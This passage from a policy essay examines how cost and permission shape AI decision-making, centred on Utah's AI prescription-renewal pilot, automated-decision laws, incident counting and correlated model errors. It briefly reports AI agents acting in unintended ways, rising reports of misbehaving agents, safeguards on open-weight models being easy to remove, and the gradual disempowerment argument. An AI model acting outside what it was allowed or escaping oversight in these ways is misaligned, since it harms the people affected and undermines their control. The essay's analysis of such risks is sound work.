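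Under the agreement, a doctor must approve each of the AI's renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state can hold the company in the first phase until the system proves consistently safe. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in that phase seven months after the launch. Nonalgorithmic describes the first limit as 250 requests for each group of medicines. The difference may reflect a later change, since the agreement allows written amendments.

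#### What the agreement rates measure

Officials, the company and news reports have given several figures for how often doctors agree with the AI. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports the state's earlier statement that doctors and the AI matched in more than 99% of cases. The state's agreement with the company gives a figure of 99.2%, which comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, none of which tested the renewal service. The other figures come from the state's data sheet on the pilot's first five months, which Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe.

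| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 99.2% | Urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's, before the pilot |
| 91% | AI recommendations to renew that the first doctor accepted |
| 97% | AI recommendations to renew that either the first or a second doctor accepted |
| 69% | Cases the AI passed to a doctor in which the doctor agreed that this was necessary |

The 91% figure is the best measure of whether a doctor would have signed the renewal. In the other 9% of cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal was fine, which raised the rate to 97%. But second doctors apparently didn't recheck the renewals that the first doctor accepted, and they might have objected to some of those.

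The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. In 100 typical cases, the first doctor would accept about 66 of the 72 renewals and agree with about 19 of the 28 referrals, for an overall agreement of about 85%. In most disagreements, the doctor thought the AI had been too cautious, which takes more time but is less likely to hurt anyone. All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic.

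Later data is less favorable. Nonalgorithmic cites an October report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Many of the others may have ended before the AI could make a recommendation, so the low completion rate doesn't contradict the 72%. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI about safety concerns. The company has reported no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing its figures for the state.

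#### The medical board's objection

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment and said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused in its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that the board's role is advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

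The strongest part of the objection is that the AI can see which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not necessarily the patient's blood tests or her doctor's notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such records matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what the pilot covers. It replies that ordinary renewals are often no better, because a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without checking recent results. The office recommended that the pilot encourage patients to share their records but not require it, and proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

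The memorandum also covers who pays for mistakes. In its terms of service, Doctronic denied liability for malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes an injury worth $500,000. The expected harm is $50 per renewal, over twelve times the fee, but under the cap the company would expect to pay 2 cents. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, and a court might not have enforced the terms. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

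#### What the pilot shows about permission

Permission determined when AI prescription renewals began. Doctronic's software and costs didn't change in a way that would explain why the renewals started in January 2026, or why in Utah. Cost probably influenced which decision the company asked to automate. Its proposal describes renewals as routine and repetitive, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) puts them at roughly 80% of all medication activity. A company looking for high volume and modest risk would choose renewals over a decision such as whether to start a patient on chemotherapy.

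The experiment is far from perfect because it involves one company in one state, and the company helped design the terms. More importantly, the AI had permission to do the task in the first phase but no authority to decide, because a doctor had to approve each prescription before it reached a pharmacy. The AI was to receive that authority later.

The review requirement also determines whether the service can make money. If a doctor's time costs $3 a minute and a review takes two minutes (invented but plausible figures), reviewing every renewal costs $6 per renewal, more than the $4 fee. Reviewing one in ten costs 60 cents per renewal. On these figures, the service is viable only once the state lets most renewals through without review. Doctronic may have accepted an early loss in the hope of reaching that point, much as Waymo's investors did.

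Utah has since gone further. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health may now use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. Doctors will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, check those for the next 500 within a day, and then review a weekly sample. Starting a medicine usually requires more judgement than renewing one, but a mistake with an acne cream is unlikely to be as serious as one with a heart drug, so the choice fits the seriousness of possible mistakes better than the difficulty of the task.

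### Whether law acts as a price or a prohibition

Some legal obstacles are costs too. Companies pay for lawyers, insurance, human reviewers and fines, and a defender of the cost view can include all of these in the break-even rule. But this works only for laws that let a company pay and then go ahead. Three laws on automated decisions show the difference.

| Law | What it restricts | What it allows |
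|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied since 2018 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that involve no real human input | Such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents |
| California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025 | Health insurers' use of AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical need | AI approvals, and denials that a licensed clinician decides |
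| The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026 | Fully automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records | Most other automated decisions, if people can contest them and ask for a human |

In practice, California's law may work more as an added cost on each denial than as a prohibition. An insurer can still run every claim through software as long as a clinician decides the denials. If regulators insist on a full review, each denial might cost the $300 assumed in the Cigna example, and the insurer would stop contesting cheap tests. If they accept a quick signature, the law adds a few cents and changes almost nothing. Its effect therefore depends more on enforcement than on wording. Because the law restricts only denials, it also gives insurers an incentive to automate approvals first.

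Article 22 combines both kinds of rule. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must offer applicants a human review, and it can budget for these reviews based on how many people ask. A lender with no valid exception must involve a person in every decision. If it ignores the rule, it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If lenders treated that fine as a price, they would break the rule whenever the savings were large enough. Researchers could test whether lenders do this by checking whether violations rise as automation gets cheaper.

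The British reform removes the general ban and keeps the safeguards, so companies can now automate many previously prohibited decisions if they pay for the safeguards. It offers a better experiment than Utah's because it covers a whole economy. Many banks and insurers use the same software in Britain and the EU, at similar cost. If the ban was holding them back, they should have begun to automate more decisions in Britain than in France or Germany after February 2026. If they haven't, the old rule probably wasn't the main obstacle. Researchers would have to count decisions that people no longer review carefully, since a company can remove a nominal reviewer without changing how decisions are made.

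Utah's earlier rule was closer to a true prohibition. Before the agreement, Doctronic couldn't have made its AI a lawful prescriber by paying a fee or buying more insurance, and a pharmacist who filled the AI's prescription would also have taken a legal risk. Counting the ban as an infinite cost would make the cost claim true by definition. The agreement replaced the ban with obligations that cost money to meet, such as monthly reports and doctors' reviews. But the state may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The AI could then no longer lawfully authorise renewals, even though each would cost Doctronic as much to process as before.

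## Where harm arrives first if cost sets the order

Utah decided when Doctronic's AI could start renewing prescriptions, but no such rule sets when AI can start making most other decisions. If cost sets the order for those, harm should appear early in bulk decisions whose errors cost the deployer little. Rarer, larger harms may also appear early where users will pay almost any price for the best system.

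### Small losses for many people

The break-even rule includes only the deployer's loss from an error, but the total harm can be much larger. The invented firm, for example, makes 5 million decisions a year and loses $5 per error. The software errs 5% of the time and a person 2%, so handing the decisions to the software adds 150,000 errors a year. The firm still saves about $37 million a year, but if each error also costs a customer $495, its customers lose about $74 million more than before.

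Few customers would pay a lawyer to recover $495, which is partly why the firm's own loss is so small. So if cost sets the order, people who can't make the deployer pay would face automated decisions early. A bank would automate refusals of $500 overdrafts long before refusals of $50 million credit lines, even if its software were equally accurate at both, because a corporate client can sue or take its business elsewhere.

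PxDx, Robodebt and MiDAS all fit this pattern, though they can't show that such harm comes first.

Cost also favours the early use of AI in fraud, because a scammer who sends a million AI-written messages loses almost nothing when one fails. In this case, however, people lose money when the software works rather than when it makes a mistake.

### Large losses from a few systems

The worked examples include a reviewer's wages but not the time lost waiting for a review. Suppose an intruder is inside a company's network and each minute of delay costs $10,000. A ten-minute review then costs $100,000 in delay, whatever the reviewer earns. An AI laboratory racing a competitor or an army expecting an attack could reason the same way.

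Such users have little reason to economise on the model, and OpenAI's spending on agents suggests that some already don't. They will want the most capable system and may let it act without approval. The broad version of the cost claim can explain why they would skip approval, since it counts the delay from checking as a cost, but capability explains which system they choose.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its AI agents acted in unintended ways, including some that involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

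Organizations that pay for the best AI don't always let it make decisions. Large trading firms can afford any model but reportedly don't let AI decide trades on its own. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. Military and intelligence bodies publish too little for outsiders to judge how much authority they give AI.

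A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a system has completed n independent runs without a disaster, statisticians usually take 3/n as the highest plausible chance of one per run. After 30,000 such runs, the chance could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. An organisation making a million runs a year could then expect up to 100 disasters each year.

### Why incident counts don't give rates

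Incident databases may show which kind of harm is arriving first. The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and experts. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a project that uses language models to classify 1,600 of those incidents by type and severity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles and listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. Most of the difference between the two totals probably comes from how each project finds and counts events.

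Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Eleven entries concerned AI agents and cybersecurity, eight concerned automated decisions by institutions and related uses of public power, and five concerned jobs, prices and profiling. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, about half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video. Most of those systems produce content and have no authority to make decisions.

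Atherton warns against treating the groups as frequencies. Many of the political entries come from Kosovo, for instance, because he searched for older cases there. The entries also vary widely in size. One of the eight on institutions covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers the alleged role of an AI targeting system in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school. Each counts as one entry, and Cigna's 300,000 denials in two months would also count as one.

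Severity ratings don't solve this problem yet. Two experts rated the harm in the same ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Even perfect ratings would leave out the number of decisions. The number of reported incidents is roughly

reports = decisions × harm per decision × share of harms reported

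If one system makes 10 million decisions and generates 100 failure reports, and another makes 10,000 decisions and generates 10, the second has a reported failure rate 100 times higher, though it would look like the smaller problem in a database of reports. Even that comparison could be wrong if the first system's victims rarely complain.

Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nobody can calculate such rates for hiring. He cites a Harvard Business School report that more than 90% of employers with applicant-tracking software rely on it for the first round of screening. But employers don't have to disclose when AI screens a candidate, and vendors don't publish how many candidates their software screens.

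Growth figures are just as hard to interpret. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* that the Loss of Control Observatory logged more than 300 reports of misbehaving agents, nearly twice as many as a month earlier. Coding-agent use inside OpenAI was also doubling roughly every month. If use elsewhere grew at a similar rate, reports could double without agents becoming less reliable.

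Self-driving cars are the main exception, because California requires companies to report both collisions and the miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used those reports to test whether the AI Incident Database alone could show when the risk was rising or falling. The trends inferred from the database matched the official data barely better than chance, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human experts who read the same data did better. If media reports track risk this poorly for car crashes, they probably do worse for refused loans.

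A single source can also change a total completely. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found two matching database entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the 2025 entries were individual cases, so nearly all of that year's estimate must come from the other six, which included an OpenAI statement about its users.

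Mengesha and colleagues also find that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow, scattered harm, so large accidents look more common relative to small losses than they are. Mandatory reporting won't correct this soon. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and only the most serious events. The EU's rules are broader, but authorities don't have to publish the reports they receive. The best evidence of small losses to many people therefore still comes from lawsuits and inquiries, which can show that the harm happened but not how common it is.

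### One mistake at many firms

When organizations share software, the same mistake can hit all of them at once. Suppose 100 banks each run their own fraud program, and each program has a 1% chance a year of a fault that wrongly freezes 10,000 accounts. On average, this happens at one bank a year. If all 100 banks use the same program, 99 years in 100 pass without the fault, and in the remaining year a million people lose access to their money at the same time.

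The average is 10,000 frozen accounts a year whether banks share a program or use different ones. But when every bank has the same fault, customers can't avoid it by switching banks, and the offices that handle complaints are likely to be overwhelmed. Sharing doesn't change each bank's own break-even calculation, so a bank has little reason to avoid the program its competitors use. Sharing also has advantages, because a vendor with many customers can afford more testing and can send a correction to all of them at once.

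Something similar has already happened with ordinary technology. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice tests with three wrong answers per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern on 568 forecasting questions, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would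 mean that they always erred together). Some answers may have leaked into the models' training data, and all three models are now old.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Random ranking is a harsh comparison, because good human recruiters would also agree about weak applicants. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that shared judgements can help applicants on average. Firms hire about as many people either way, and applicants with several offers can choose the best one.

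In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate bias from agreement about merit. They gave ten models a job advertisement and two invented CVs, then varied the name and graduation date on one CV to suggest a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs but also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Bone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which discrimination by human employers varied widely between firms. An applicant who met a prejudiced employer could try another, but that helps less if every employer's software has the same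 bias. However, the ten models were small, and the study involved no real employers.

### When many firms pass break-even together

A fall in the price of a shared system can also make delegation worthwhile for many firms at once. If the vendor charges per decision, whether a firm saves money doesn't depend on how many decisions it makes. In the invented example with $5 errors, every firm saves money once the price falls below $7.85 per decision, whether the firm makes 5,000 decisions a year or 5 million.

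Other firms normally learn from early adopters' mistakes. If most firms adopt a system within a few months, regulators and courts have less time to learn from those mistakes. Firms have different wages, contracts and habits, so they wouldn't all switch on the same day, but a price cut could still compress a decade of adoption into a year or two.

Cheaper AI also helps attackers. The Financial Policy Committee warns that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could cost less to use than proprietary ones and have safeguards that are easier to remove. Attackers could then find weaknesses that many firms share and disrupt them together. The committee expects the same abilities to help defenders find and fix those weaknesses. If the committee is right, large accidents won't come only from users who can afford the most expensive systems.

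Harm can occur even when every system works as intended. Business Quarter reports the committee's concern that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a larger harm, in which people lose some of their influence over economies and governments as AI replaces their work. This requires neither a mistake nor an AI that seizes power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. Without that need, for example, strikes matter less to a firm, and a state that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens than one that taxes wages.

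Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process, with firms that insist on strict human oversight losing out to rivals that let AI decide. Each handover can pass the break-even test because the test omits the influence people lose collectively.

The process can also reinforce itself. Firms that grow rich from automation can lobby against limits on it, and people who expect machines to take over a skill have less reason to learn it. In the milder outcome, people become wealthier but have less and less influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could permanently disempower humanity, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

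Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this argument technology pushes society in one direction, and that the argument leaves out how people push back. The argument includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects protest, political conflict and differences between countries to redirect or even reverse the process. People may also react to what they believe AI will do, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

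This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default future, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars within about three weeks of one terrible accident, while Australia kept Robodebt going through three years of heavy criticism. Officials seem to act faster when the harm is visible and one agency can stop it. A slow loss of influence across a whole economy would not be visible in that way, and no single agency could stop it.

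Cheaper labour could also slow the process, as it does in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. But people would then keep their jobs partly by accepting lower pay, which would do little to protect their influence.

The claim about governments is also uncertain. Oil revenue lets some governments depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of these governments treat their citizens badly. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even if citizens lose economic leverage, at least when most people still work.

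The claim about competition is easier to test. Researchers could compare the growth of firms that keep human approval with that of similar firms that drop it. The British survey of financial firms suggests that competition hadn't yet forced most of them to give agents broad autonomy.

### Policies that change the break-even rule

Governments can change the cost of delegation in several ways. The table applies them to the firm with 5 million decisions a year and counts the full $500 of harm from each error. A careful review costs $6 and catches four out of five errors.

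| Policy | Cheapest option for the firm | Wrong decisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Software without review | 250,000 |
| The firm pays $500 for every error | Software with careful review | 50,000 |
| Careful review of every case, strictly enforced | Software with careful review | 50,000 |
| Review of every case, but a quick signature is enough | Software with a 10-cent signature | 250,000 |
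| A right of appeal that 5% of wronged customers use | Software without review | 237,500 after appeals |
| No system may decide more than 200,000 cases | People | 100,000 |

**Liability** raises the firm's loss per error. In this example, careful review pays for itself once an error costs the firm $150, so the firm would have to bear only 30% of the harm. But most people never claim. If 5% do, each successful claim must cost the firm $3,000, six times the harm, to have the same effect. Group lawsuits and fines can make up the difference, but compensation for individual losses usually can't.

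Liability works less well for very large accidents, because a company with $100 million can't pay for $10 billion of damage. Catalini and colleagues want rules that make firms bear the cost of such extreme losses, and they expect a market to develop for insuring what AI systems do. But Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims. Insurers need reliable failure rates to set premiums, and few uses of AI have them.

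**Mandatory review** raises the cost of checking. The firm in the table would save about $28 million a year by having staff sign off on cases without checking them, so the rule achieves little without inspection. A regulator could plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewing everything a fast-moving agent does may be impossible. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called relying on a human for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

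**Appeal rights** raise the firm's loss per error only to the extent that people use them. Even public complaints often get no recorded answer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Only 48 were tagged as having a response from a developer, deployer or anyone else, though the database may have missed some responses. Appeals can't undo a disaster, but they would be more powerful if one success obliged the firm to recheck every case with the same fault. Under that rule, a few hundred Robodebt appeals could have corrected debts for people who never complained.

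Limits on how many decisions the software can make raise the fixed cost per decision, which can make the software uneconomic. They also cap the damage from a repeated fault. They work only if the firm can't avoid them by running a second copy of the same software. Utah's staged pilot uses volume better, by allowing more unreviewed renewals as evidence accumulates.

Limits on scope restrict what a system may do or reach. For powerful agents, they have an advantage over liability because they still protect people when the deployer couldn't pay for the damage.

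### What higher costs would delay

All of these policies can also delay systems that would do better than people. Suppose the software in the example improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, half as often as a person. If a mandatory review cost $9 per case, the firm would go back to human decisions at $8 each, and 50,000 more customers a year would get a wrong answer. The car loan experiment and the diabetic eye system show that this risk is real.

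This criticism applies more to some policies than to others. Liability can apply equally to human and machine errors, since the loss per error appears on both sides of the break-even rule. If each error costs $500 and the software errs 1% of the time, the machine costs $5.42 per decision and the person costs $18, so full liability would speed up the handover. Mandatory review and volume limits add costs only to the machine, however accurate it is, so they need regular revision as systems improve.

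The Financial Policy Committee takes a similar view of trade-offs in finance. It wants proportionate measures that help firms contain disruption and recover from it, and doesn't expect to prevent every failure.

The objection that delaying automation preserves human error is weakest where nobody made the decision before. At Cigna, delaying the use of PxDx on claims for a nerve damage test would have preserved payments to patients and doctors rather than human error.
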